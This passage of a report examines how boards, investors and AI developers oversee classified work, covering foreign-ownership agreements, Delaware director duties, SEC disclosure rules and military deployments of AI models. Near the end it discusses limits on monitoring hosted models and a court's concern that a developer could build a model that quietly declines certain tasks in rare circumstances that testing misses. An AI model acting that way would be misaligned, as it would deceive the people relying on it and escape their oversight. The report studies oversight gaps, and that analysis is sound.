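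Other owners had financial power over their companies. One proxy company owed its owner more than it was worth, and a proxy holder said the company would probably have closed without the loans. Another depended on parent-guaranteed loans from banks that the parent's home government owned. A third could sell electronic equipment and services only to the US government under a distribution agreement with its owner.

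The third company's proxy holders did challenge the owner. They complained to the government and negotiated a more flexible application of the agreement, although its wording stayed the same. The government had approved the restriction when the foreign owner bought the company, and had missed a problem that later threatened the business.

Minority investors could have considerable power too. Foreign investors held 49 percent of one aerospace company and four of its ten board seats. Any one of their directors could block 16 kinds of decision, including the annual budget and strategic plan, and any two could block 11 more. DCSA's predecessor objected that the company's special agreement was too weak, but the Pentagon's policy office overruled it. A 1992 revision let the foreign directors use their vetoes only when the outside members of the security committee were present at the board meeting.

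Today, a company like this would normally need a security control agreement. The case is still relevant to AI companies whose investors have negotiated special rights, because counting shares or board seats would have understated the foreign investors' power.

### A board that had not met in person for four years

GAO found a different kind of weakness at another company under a proxy agreement. Its three proxy holders met only twice a year, and only one of them sat on the board. The board had not met in person for four years. It made decisions by telephone and did little except elect the company's officers.

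The foreign parent chose the chief executive. The proxy holders asked the parent about the candidate's background and then confirmed its choice. The security officer approved all visits by the parent's employees, although approving them was the proxy holders' responsibility.

The parent therefore had influence over the most important appointment but no right to inspect the classified work. The proxy holders had authority to supervise the company but used it little. If a classified project had gone badly wrong, managers could have hidden the problem from both the parent and the proxy holders for a long time.

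GAO did not report that this happened. Its auditors examined minutes and attendance records, which are good evidence that supervision was lacking but do not show that any harm resulted. The warning signs were few meetings, missing directors and visit forms signed by the wrong person, all simple enough for an inspector to find.

### Trouble that the owner cannot see

A mitigation agreement can work as intended and still leave the owner unaware of a serious problem. GAO's reviews mainly examined the protection of classified information from foreign owners, so they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

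An owner can detect financial trouble more easily than any other kind, and much more easily than a security failure. The owners of the indebted companies in the 1996 review knew about the companies' difficulties because they were lending them money or guaranteeing their loans.

Suppose the example AI company is under a proxy agreement and finds that hackers have entered the network holding its classified model. The security officer must tell the committee, and the company must report the intrusion to the government. The annual compliance report goes to DCSA, not to the owner, so the owner's first sign of trouble might be an unexpected expense in the accounts. The owner could ask about it in writing, but the proxy holders could not reveal anything classified in their answer.

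Under a special security agreement, the owner's inside directors would be more likely to learn that something had happened. They could ask about the cost, question the chief executive and vote on a larger security budget. But they still could not read the classified investigation or check whether management's summary was complete.

The outside directors could read it if they had the necessary clearance and a need to know. They would then have to decide how much of the unclassified part to share with the rest of the board. If they had approved the weak security measures themselves, they would have a personal reason to say as little as possible.

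## What directors and shareholders without clearances can still oversee

Like a foreign owner's directors under a special security agreement, uncleared directors of an American-owned company must supervise work whose files they cannot read. Most of the important rulings on directors' duty to supervise come from Delaware.

### The duty to oversee

Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, described the duty in 1996 in a case about Caremark. This health-care company had paid about $250 million after federal investigators accused it of paying doctors for referrals, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent it. Later decisions settled on two ways in which directors can be liable:

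- They never try to set up a system for reporting problems to the board.
- They set one up but consciously fail to monitor it.

Judges often call a claim that directors failed in their oversight possibly the hardest in corporate law to win. Shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job, and not just that they were careless.

The Delaware Supreme Court, in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), allowed such a claim to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Company records suggested that the board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors replied that the government regularly inspected the plants and that managers briefed them on "operational issues." The court rejected this argument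 and said that compliance with food regulations showed at best that managers were following standard rules, not that the board was monitoring safety.

Two years later, Vice Chancellor Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, applied the same reasoning to the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. Boeing's board had five committees, including Special Programs, which oversaw classified work, but none was responsible for airplane safety. Employees also had no channel for bringing safety concerns to the board. Zurn was deciding only whether the suit could continue, so she assumed the shareholders' allegations were true. The case settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*.

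The failed claims show how little a board has to do. In one case the Delaware Supreme Court discussed, a bank had paid $50 million in fines because employees broke the Bank Secrecy Act. Its directors won because they had approved procedures and received periodic reports. General Motors' directors also won, although shareholders argued that the company's reporting system should have been better.

### When federal law hides part of the business

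No court appears to have decided how this duty applies to directors who are not allowed to see the work they supervise. The cases suggest that they would not be liable just for not knowing classified facts. The Caremark opinion accepted that directors cannot have detailed information about every part of a large company, and a director cannot consciously ignore a report that the law kept from them.

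A board that made no arrangements would have a weaker defense. In the nine-director AI company from the earlier examples, the chief executive may be the only director with a clearance. If the other eight never ask for an unclassified report on the Secret contract, they could not safely rely on DCSA's inspections as a defense. Blue Bell's directors tried a similar argument and lost. DCSA's inspections also focus on whether the company protects classified information, not on whether the project is safe, profitable or legal.

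The result could depend on how important the contract was. Zurn called airplane safety "mission critical" to Boeing and said boards must supervise such matters more rigorously. A contract that employs 60 of an AI company's 3,000 people might not be mission critical based on size alone, but it might be if the company's model helped to choose military targets, because a serious error could kill people and threaten the rest of the business.

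Directors without clearances have little excuse for ignoring problems in classified work, because many of the warning signs are unclassified. These include a poor inspection rating, a security officer's sudden resignation or an unexplained loss on a contract. A director who sees one can ask a cleared colleague or lawyer to investigate.

Shareholders would have trouble proving that directors ignored a warning. They must support their complaint with specific facts, which the shareholder who sued Blue Bell's directors found in company records. Delaware's inspection law, as published on Counsel Stack, lets shareholders with a proper purpose see minutes of the board and its committees, and materials that the board received for its decisions. Faegre Drinker's *What To Do When Your Company Receives a Stockholder Demand* (2022, since updated) explains that this list comes from amendments that took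 effect on March 25, 2025. But a company would have to remove classified passages before handing over the records. If the case reached court, the government could also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out.

A shareholder could therefore show fairly easily that a board had no committee for classified work, because companies usually publish their committee charters. It would be much harder to show that such a committee existed and ignored a classified warning.

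### A director's right to company records

In Kalisman v. Friedman (2013), Delaware's leading case on directors' access to company records, the hotel company Morgans refused to give a director legal advice it had received about a planned transaction. The director's investment firm owned about 13.9 percent of the company's stock. The Delaware Court of Chancery granted his request for information, within limits. A company may not choose which directors see its legal advice, according to Mondaq's *Corporation can't share privileged materials with some directors but not all*.

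A director's right to information is "essentially unfettered," in a phrase that Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Information Rights of Conflicted Directors* takes from earlier rulings. A company can nevertheless withhold privileged material from a director in three situations:

- The director agreed to the restriction in advance.
- The board openly formed a committee that properly excludes the director.
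- The director and the company have become opponents, so the director can no longer reasonably expect to be a client of the company's lawyers.

Delaware judges developed these exceptions for legal advice, but the first two resemble the usual arrangements for classified work. A director who votes for a resolution excluding them from classified information has arguably agreed to the restriction in advance. A committee of cleared directors would fit the second exception.

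Even if neither exception applied, federal law would probably block a director's demand for classified company records, because a state court is very unlikely to order a company to break federal secrecy rules. But no court appears to have ruled on such a demand.

Directors and managers are more likely to disagree about unclassified records. A chief executive might refuse to discuss a program's budget because "that's the classified side of the business," even though the budget is not classified. An exclusion resolution does not authorize this, because it covers only classified information. The director can ask for a version with the classified parts removed and, if necessary, ask a court to order its release.

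### Relying on people who have access

Delaware's corporation statute protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees or board committees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on outside experts, if the company chose the experts with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the experts' competence.

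This protection should help uncleared directors who receive an unclassified report from a cleared committee. No court appears to have decided how far it protects directors who have no legal way to check what the report is based on. Directors often rely on technical reports they could not have written, but they can normally hire a second expert. For a classified project, the government may refuse that expert access.

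It therefore matters who reports to the board. If the chief executive is the only cleared director, the other eight depend on the chief executive's account of his or her own performance. They can probably rely on that account while nothing looks wrong, but after a warning sign, relying on it alone would be much harder to defend as good faith.

### Board committees for classified business

Several large defense contractors that are not under foreign control have a permanent board committee for classified work. These committees resemble the government security committees described earlier, but they oversee the business as well as its security. The table compares Lockheed Martin's *Classified Business and Security Committee Charter* (2026), Boeing's *Special Programs Committee Charter* (2024) and RTX's *Special Activities Committee Charter* (2025).

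| | Lockheed Martin | Boeing | RTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | At least three, all independent of management, including one from the audit committee | At least three, of whom two must be independent; fewer if too few directors have clearances | No minimum number or independence rule in this charter |
| Clearances | Every member | Every member | Every member must obtain those the government requires |
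| Main subjects | Strategy, finances and risks of classified work; security of staff, data, sites and suppliers; inspection results | Strategy, finances, staffing, risks and internal controls of classified work | Risky classified programs and acquisitions; product cybersecurity; gaps in technology |
| Meetings | At least two a year | As often as the committee considers necessary | As its duties require |
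| What the full board receives | A report of every action at its next meeting, as far as classification allows | Recommendations that do not reveal classified information | Reports and recommendations when appropriate |

Under the charter Lockheed Martin amended on October 9, 2026, its committee must assess how artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies affect classified programs. The committee also reviews important findings by DCSA and customers, so independent directors learn of security problems without relying on management's summary.

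Even this committee's members don't routinely hold permanent access to programs that have their own access restrictions. The company requests this access from the government when the committee needs it. Under the charter, others determine whether the financial statements are complete and accurate where they concern classified work.

Lockheed Martin's full board can normally revise what the committee does, so uncleared directors could overturn a decision without being allowed to read the reasons for it. They are more likely to accept it, which gives the committee's four members considerable influence. Lockheed Martin is incorporated in Maryland, so Delaware's rulings do not bind it, but its charter is still a useful model.

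Two of those four members are Heather Wilson, a former Secretary of the Air Force, and John Aquilino, a retired admiral. Former officials often know how classified programs work and may already have been through the clearance process, but they may be reluctant to question programs or agencies they used to run. Boeing has a plan in case fewer than three willing and able directors have the right clearances. That seems prudent, since the government has recently removed clearances from some former officials who sit on company boards.

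RTX makes the clearest connection between secrecy and product safety. Its committee for classified programs supports the committee that oversees product safety, and RTX's *Governance and Public Policy Committee Charter* directs the safety committee to coordinate with it on classified products. This is a sensible precaution after the Boeing ruling. Before the crashes, Boeing had a committee for classified programs, but its board had nobody assigned to airplane safety.

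Cubic's *Classified Business Oversight Committee*, an undated charter from a smaller contractor, is looser. It lets executives fill up to a third of the seats and says only that clearances may be "necessary or desirable." An uncleared member could still review training, general policies and unclassified financial results. But if no independent member had a clearance, the committee could not check what management told it about a classified project.

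None of these charters specifies the minimum that uncleared directors must be told. A board could fix that by requiring the committee to report, at every meeting, how many programs it reviewed, whether there were any it could not access, and whether it had unresolved concerns about legality or safety. If even the number of programs is classified, the committee could say whether it had reviewed all of them.

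The nine-director AI company could not form a committee like Lockheed Martin's if the chief executive were its only cleared director. But under DCSA's practice for corporations without a chair, five directors would need clearances, including four besides the chief executive. If at least three of those four were independent of management, the company could form a similar committee.

### What an uncleared board can usually review

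The government tells a contractor which facts about a contract are classified, and many ordinary business facts are not. The table shows what uncleared directors can usually see. A particular contract may have stricter rules.

| Subject | Usually available | Possibly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Total sales, profits and losses from classified work | Figures for a particular program |
| Headcount | The number of cleared staff, vacancies and resignations | Who works on a sensitive program and what they do |
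| Legal exposure | The existence of a lawsuit or investigation, and its likely cost | The facts behind the dispute |
| Audit results | Whether auditors found weak financial controls | The transactions they tested |
| Compliance | DCSA's rating, which runs from superior to unsatisfactory, and overdue corrections | Details of a security weakness |
| Usage policies | What the company allows customers to do and who can approve exceptions | How a customer used the product in an operation |

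In a few cases, the customer's identity or even the contract's existence is classified. Management may then include the revenue in a larger total, as long as the total does not reveal the classified information. If the AI company had only one classified customer, a line for "classified revenue" could reveal how much that customer was spending. The company would have to ask the contracting agency what it could tell the board.

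Uncleared directors have the most influence before the company accepts a contract. They can decide, for example, that the company's models may not select targets without human approval, or that it will refuse any program that no independent director can review. They can adopt such rules without seeing classified information, but they need someone with access to check whether the company follows them.

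A board could also require a cleared independent director to approve any exception to its policy. If an agency asked for a use that the policy did not allow, that director would hear about it even if the rest of the board could not. The company would have to tell the agency about this requirement before signing the contract, because a director who later held up an urgent request might seem to be harming the contract.

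### What investors lose

Shareholders know less than directors. In a public company, they depend mainly on its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SEC Rule 0-6 forbids companies to include classified information in those filings (*Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*, Code of Federal Regulations).

The company must show the material to the responsible agency before filing. It then files the agency's statement that the information is classified or that a decision is pending. The company may rely on this statement when it leaves something out. The eCFR has a matching rule for the prospectuses that companies give to buyers of new shares.

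A separate exception concerns a company's own accounts. Public companies must normally keep accurate books and maintain controls over their money and assets. Under section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, these duties do not apply to someone who cooperates with the head of a federal agency on a national security matter, if all of the following are true:

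- The agency is responsible for national security matters.
- Its head has issued a specific, written directive for that act of cooperation.
- The President has authorized the agency head to issue such directives.
- The directive sets out the facts and circumstances that justify the exception.

A directive expires after a year unless the agency renews it in writing. Every October 1, the agency head must send the House and Senate intelligence committees a summary of the directives in force during the previous year. Shareholders have no right to see this summary, so they depend on Congress to notice any abuse.

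The national security exception to the bookkeeping duties dates from the debate over the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which introduced those duties. A proposal kept by the SEC Historical Society (1977) warned that, without an exception, a company might break the law by keeping national security matters out of its books or from its accountants. President George W. Bush delegated the authority over such directives to the Director of National Intelligence in 2006. There appears to be no public count of the directives.

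Without a directive, a company must record a classified contract as accurately as any other, although it may have to keep some of the records in a secure room. This exception covers only the duties to keep books and controls, and does not allow companies to mislead investors about their business.

Outside auditors have to examine the classified part of the accounts, and the usual clearance rules apply to them and their firm. An uncleared partner who signs the audit opinion must rely on cleared colleagues for that part. Investors can read the opinion but usually cannot tell how much classified work the auditors examined.

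Large losses on classified programs can still become public. In July 2025, Lockheed Martin announced a $950 million loss on a classified aeronautics program. Investors learned the size of the loss but not what the company was building, so they could not easily judge whether more losses were likely.

Defense contractors typically warn in their annual reports that they cannot give details of classified programs, which makes the risks harder for investors to assess. These general warnings are of limited use. In its 2026 prospectus, SpaceX cautions that the past events it mentions among its risks, whether secret or not, are "not intended to be a complete listing." A reader therefore can't conclude from a problem's absence in the prospectus that it has never happened. Journalists or customers may report ordinary business problems that a company leaves out, but they could be committing a crime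 if they obtained and published classified details.

Investors who suspect a problem may also find it hard to sue. Ervine (2026) explains in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal* that SpaceX is a Texas company, and Texas law lets it bar shareholders from suing on its behalf unless they own 3 percent of its shares. Most ordinary investors could never own that much of a company that size.

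### Joseph Nacchio's secret contracts

Joseph Nacchio was chief executive of Qwest, a telephone company, when he sold large amounts of its stock in early 2001. Federal prosecutors later charged him with insider trading, arguing that he knew Qwest was likely to miss its financial targets and sold before investors found out.

Part of his proposed defense was that he had good reason to be optimistic but could not tell anyone what it was. He had a clearance and said he knew of classified government contracts that Qwest expected to win, which most of his colleagues did not know about. On this account, the internal warnings about revenue were too pessimistic because the people who wrote them lacked this information.

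A defendant who wants to use classified evidence must follow the Classified Information Procedures Act. The judge reviews the evidence, in a closed hearing if necessary, decides what is relevant and admissible, and can replace secret details with an unclassified summary. Judge Edward Nottingham restricted Nacchio's use of the classified material, and the jury never heard his full account of the contracts. In April 2007, the jury convicted him on 19 of 42 counts. He received a six-year prison sentence, later reduced to 70 months.

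A panel of the federal appeals court in Denver ordered a new trial in 2008 because the trial judge had excluded testimony from an economics expert. The full court reinstated the conviction by five votes to four the next year, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The appeals therefore left the restrictions on classified evidence in place.

In court papers unsealed in October 2007, Nacchio also claimed that the National Security Agency had withheld work from Qwest after the company refused a request he considered illegal. The papers were heavily redacted and gave his side of the story. The verdict does not settle whether he was right about the agency or whether the expected contracts were real.

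The case is weak evidence that secrecy rules led to a wrongful conviction. Even if the contracts were real, good news that investors did not know about would be a poor excuse for selling shares while hiding bad news. If anything, someone who privately expected large new contracts had a reason to keep the shares.

But the case does show the problem an uncleared board faces when a chief executive says secret contracts will let the company meet its forecast. The directors cannot check the claim themselves, but they could ask a cleared independent director to do so, and they could leave unconfirmed classified work out of the company's public forecasts. They could also require executives who know important classified facts to get a cleared lawyer's approval before selling shares. None of these safeguards would reveal the contracts to the rest of the board.

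### Questions an uncleared director can ask

A director may lawfully ask these questions without a clearance. Whoever answers them must leave out anything classified and say that they have done so.

- Which independent directors can review our classified work, and is any of it closed to all of them?
- When did they last review it, and do they have unresolved concerns about its legality or safety?
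- How much revenue and how many jobs would we lose if the classified contracts ended?
- What rating did DCSA last give us, and which corrections are overdue?
- Do our usage policies apply to classified customers, and who can approve an exception?
- How can a cleared employee report suspected wrongdoing to someone outside the program?
- Have cleared lawyers and auditors who don't work on the program examined it?
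- If you can't answer one of these questions, is the answer actually classified, and who confirmed that?

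## Who can see classified work at AI companies

Outsiders mostly cannot find out who can review classified work at the companies whose AI models the US military uses. The developers have announced their agreements with the Pentagon and described some technical arrangements, but none appears to have published how many of its employees hold clearances.

### The Pentagon's classified-network agreements

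On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. They are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX (which now includes the AI developer xAI), and Reflection, a startup that NVIDIA backs. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), some already had contracts while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not announce when the models would be available or what, if anything, it was paying.

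The agreements cover networks at two levels. Impact Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026), and Impact Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. These levels are ratings for networks and cloud services, not facility clearances. Running its model on a Secret network does not by itself give a company the right to read what soldiers type into the model.

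OpenAI had reached an earlier agreement for classified use on February 27, and xAI had signed one before that, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, said both companies had accepted terms that refer to existing laws and include agreed safety mechanisms, and that Anthropic had rejected the same compromise.

Most of the contract terms are secret. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), sent in July, says the Pentagon has released "no meaningful information" about contractual guardrails against misuse. The contracts will probably include "any lawful use" language, because in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to add it to its AI contracts within 180 days.

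### Anthropic's classified work and its exclusion

Anthropic's model Claude was the first to enter classified systems, through a 2024 partnership with AWS and the software company Palantir. That year, Anthropic also worked with the Department of Energy to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). It later built "Claude Gov" models, which refuse fewer requests involving classified documents and military operations than the civilian versions. In 2025, it signed its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's AI office, which made similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.

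The Pentagon then asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons without human oversight. On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

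| Law behind the designation | Court | Early ruling | Main ruling | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defense procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal district court in Northern California | March 26: for Anthropic | August 27: designation unlawful | Observers expected the government to appeal |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) | April 8: refused to block the designation | September 25: upheld the designation, 2–1 | Anthropic's request for a rehearing undecided on November 20 |

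In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after calling it a risk, which was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) describes the three appeals judges in Washington as far more sympathetic to the government from the start.

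The D.C. Circuit directly reviews designations under the 2018 act (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). Its September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from Defense Department work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

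The Pentagon began moving its classified work off Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told reporters on September 10 that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's Maven, which the military uses to analyze battlefield data, had switched months earlier, and its users now had newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The Pentagon may not have stopped using Anthropic's models entirely, since Breaking Defense noted reports in May that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban.

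A supply chain designation restricts what the government buys. It does not cancel anyone's clearance, and Anthropic told the court in March that its employees still had theirs. But if Anthropic has a facility clearance, the designation could eventually lead to the loss of that clearance by leaving the company without classified work.

### Three routes onto a classified network

A developer's model can reach classified users in three ways, and the choice largely determines what the developer's own staff may see.

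When a developer holds a facility clearance and contracts directly with an agency, its cleared employees can see prompts and outputs if the contract gives them a task that requires it. General concern about how the military uses the model does not entitle a cleared safety researcher to read transcripts. The contract has to make safety review part of the work.

In a subcontract, the developer works for a cleared contractor that deals with the agency. If the developer's employees will see classified information, the developer still needs its own facility clearance, which the contractor can sponsor. The contractor controls the flow of information, since it usually hears from the customer first and decides how much it has to tell the developer about a problem. A developer without a clearance can give only unclassified help, such as advice on installing the model.

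An AI developer can deliver its model to a cleared cloud or software company, which runs it. The developer needs no facility clearance just to supply the model. Government users and the hosting company's cleared staff handle all of the model's inputs and outputs.

The table shows the usual position. A contract can widen or narrow it, and few of these contracts are public.

| | Direct contract | Subcontract | Hosted model |
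|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer need a facility clearance? | Yes | Yes, if its staff will see classified information | No |
| Who can see prompts and outputs? | Government users and the developer's cleared staff with a task | Government users, the contractor's cleared staff and any cleared developer staff it involves | Government users and the host's cleared staff |
| Who keeps the logs? | The agency, the developer or its cloud provider | Usually the agency or the contractor | The agency or the host |
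| Who learns of an incident? | The agency and the developer | The agency and the contractor, then perhaps the developer | The agency and the host |
| Can the developer's safety staff investigate? | Yes, if they have clearances and the contract includes it | Only if the contractor and the agency agree | Only from an unclassified description |

Suppose a model misreads a classified report and gives an analyst the wrong location for a hospital. If the developer has a direct contract, a cleared safety researcher there could open the transcript and look for the cause. If the developer is a subcontractor, the main contractor might send the developer's engineers a summary. If the model runs on someone else's servers, the developer might hear only that the model "confuses coordinates in long documents." Its researchers would have to reproduce the error with public maps, and they could not be sure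 they had found the same fault.

This separation is greatest for models whose weights are public. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it, so an agency could run such a model on its own servers without the developer knowing. Michael said in May that the Pentagon's new suppliers included open-source ones.

### What the host keeps from the developer

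The separation between host and developer is partly technical, according to *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026). An analyst types a question, and the software searches a secure library that holds only the documents this analyst may see. It passes the relevant passages to the model, which runs on secure servers and writes an answer. Many systems then erase the exchange from the model's working memory. The model's weights have not changed, so it has not learned the secret and cannot repeat it to another user.

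This also protects need-to-know among analysts. A specialist on Iraq who asks about agents in China gets nothing, because the library contains no such files. But erasing exchanges can destroy evidence. Unless the host keeps a separate log, an investigator may not be able to find out what someone asked the model to do.

Training a model on classified files would remove much of this protection, and German mentions a report that the Pentagon was discussing such training. A user who asked the right question might get the model to repeat secrets from its training. The government would presumably have to treat the model's weights as classified, so most of the researchers who built the original model could no longer examine the new version.

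Anthropic's court filings give the fullest public account of a developer's position under this arrangement. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in April that it has no visibility into or technical control over its deployed technology, and no "kill switch," according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive who had earlier overseen AI deployments for government clients at AWS, stated in a declaration that Anthropic loses all access once a third-party contractor runs Claude on a government system cut off from outside networks, according to a summary by AIChief.

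These statements helped Anthropic's case, because a company that cannot access its model cannot sabotage it remotely. The government largely did not challenge them. S&P Global reported that at a hearing in California, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model, and conceded that the government had no evidence that the company could update Claude without the Pentagon's consent, although an audit was under way.

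The appeals court upheld the designation anyway. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform certain national security work. Isolation does not address that fear, because a developer makes such choices before delivery, when it has full access to the model and the customer does not. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon can test each model before using it. Tests can find an obvious refusal, but they are less likely to find a behavior that appears only in rare circumstances.

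Anthropic banned two uses of Claude, but in the position it described, its safety staff could not see whether anyone on a classified network was breaking the ban. The company had to rely on the customer's promise, the model's trained refusals and reports from the companies running the model.

### OpenAI's "cleared personnel in the loop"

OpenAI says that it avoided this problem. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company describes a deployment with three kinds of protection:

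- The model runs only in the cloud, never on devices such as drones, and OpenAI operates the software that enforces its safety rules.
- Cleared OpenAI engineers work alongside the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop."
- The contract allows all lawful purposes but sets limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-stakes automated decisions.

OpenAI says this lets it independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden uses. A classifier can check prompts inside a classified network without anyone at OpenAI reading them, so one cleared researcher could in principle monitor a very large number of conversations.

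As described, the arrangement is stronger than Anthropic's was, because a hosted model gives the developer no view of its use. How much stronger depends on what happens after the classifier flags something, which OpenAI does not explain. The phrase "in the loop" could mean that a cleared researcher can open the conversation and stop the use, which would give the company real oversight. It could also mean that the alert goes only to the customer, in which case OpenAI would be verifying little more than that its software is running.

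Even a researcher who read every flagged prompt would struggle to enforce some of the contract's limits. The contract bars the model from directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The researcher probably couldn't tell from a single prompt whether a human will approve the strike, or whether the policy requires one to. OpenAI could end the contract over a violation, but only if it detected the violation.

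The account also predates the May agreements. On March 2, OpenAI added that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use its services without a new agreement. Two months later, the Pentagon approved models from eight companies, including OpenAI, for networks up to Impact Level 7. By September, OpenAI's models were in Maven, another company's product. It is not public whether OpenAI still runs the safety software in each of these places, or whether its researchers can see Maven's logs.

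### Which developers hold clearances

No AI developer in the May agreements appears to have published the level of its facility clearance. This is little evidence of what clearances they hold, because the regulation forbids companies to advertise a clearance.

Anthropic made the most direct statement of any of the developers, telling the court in its complaint that the government had "consistently provided" the security clearances its personnel needed for classified work. OpenAI's account refers to cleared engineers and researchers. These personal clearances make it likely that each company also has a facility clearance, since an employee normally cannot do classified work for a company without one. They do not prove it, because a person can also hold a clearance through a government agency or another contractor.

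AWS, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX were government suppliers long before these agreements, so each probably has at least one legal entity with a clearance, but it is harder to tell which one. The cleared entity could be a subsidiary that sells to the government, while the researchers who train the company's models work for an uncleared parent. NVIDIA and Reflection could supply models or software for others to run without holding a clearance themselves.

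| Company | What it or the government has disclosed | Level of facility clearance | Number of cleared staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cleared engineers, and cleared safety and alignment researchers | Not public | Not public |
| Anthropic | Employees with clearances for classified work, still valid in March 2026 | Not public | Not public |
| SpaceX (including xAI) | Agreements to run its models on classified networks | Not public | Not public |
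| Google, Microsoft, AWS, Oracle, NVIDIA and Reflection | Agreements to run their AI on classified networks | Not public | Not public |

A company could usually publish more than this without revealing a secret. For instance, it could publish how many of its safety researchers have clearances, so outsiders would know whether "in the loop" means two people or fifty.

### Restrictions that have nothing to do with clearances

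Several other government actions in 2026 limited who could use or learn about AI models. Each has its own legal basis, although news reports sometimes describe them in similar terms. The limits may still apply to someone who has a clearance.

| Restriction | Who was cut off | Legal power | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export order on two Anthropic models | All foreign persons, in the United States or abroad | Export Administration Regulations | Lifted on June 30, 2026 |
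| Federal framework for testing models | Anyone without access to the framework or its classified tests | Executive Order 14409, which is voluntary for companies | Still unpublished in October 2026 |
| Cryptography findings | People outside the groups that the companies chose | The companies' control over their own research | In place on December 5, 2026 |

### The June export order

On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export or transfer two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Under the Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country.

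Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. It also had to stop its own foreign employees from using them, so researchers could have lost access to a model they had helped build, although nothing about it was classified. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, but only for these two models, and it could send a similar letter about another developer's next model.

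Investors noticed that the government could switch off Anthropic's flagship product overnight. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and Fortune (2026) questioned whether the company's valuation of nearly $1 trillion reflected that risk.

This order separated people differently than the clearance rules do. It did not apply to green-card holders at Anthropic, although they cannot get ordinary clearances. It also did not apply to American engineers without clearances, who still may not read any classified prompts.

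### Foreign researchers and Memorandum 11

Nationality restrictions affect AI developers more than most contractors. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. Figures for individual companies are not public.

That percentage does not measure how many researchers are ineligible for a clearance. It includes immigrants who have become citizens, and it may include Americans who studied abroad. Both groups can apply, although DCSA might look closely at their foreign ties. MacroPolo estimated that 38 percent of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. This estimate has the same limitation, because where someone studied is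 weak evidence of their present citizenship.

About a week before the export order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models, and lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as a possible form of help. The memorandum does not require companies to accept the help, and vetting under it would not amount to a clearance.

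A company cannot use the clearance system to vet an engineer who guards the weights of a commercial model but does no classified work. That engineer may be a more attractive target for foreign spies than a colleague who reads Secret documents.

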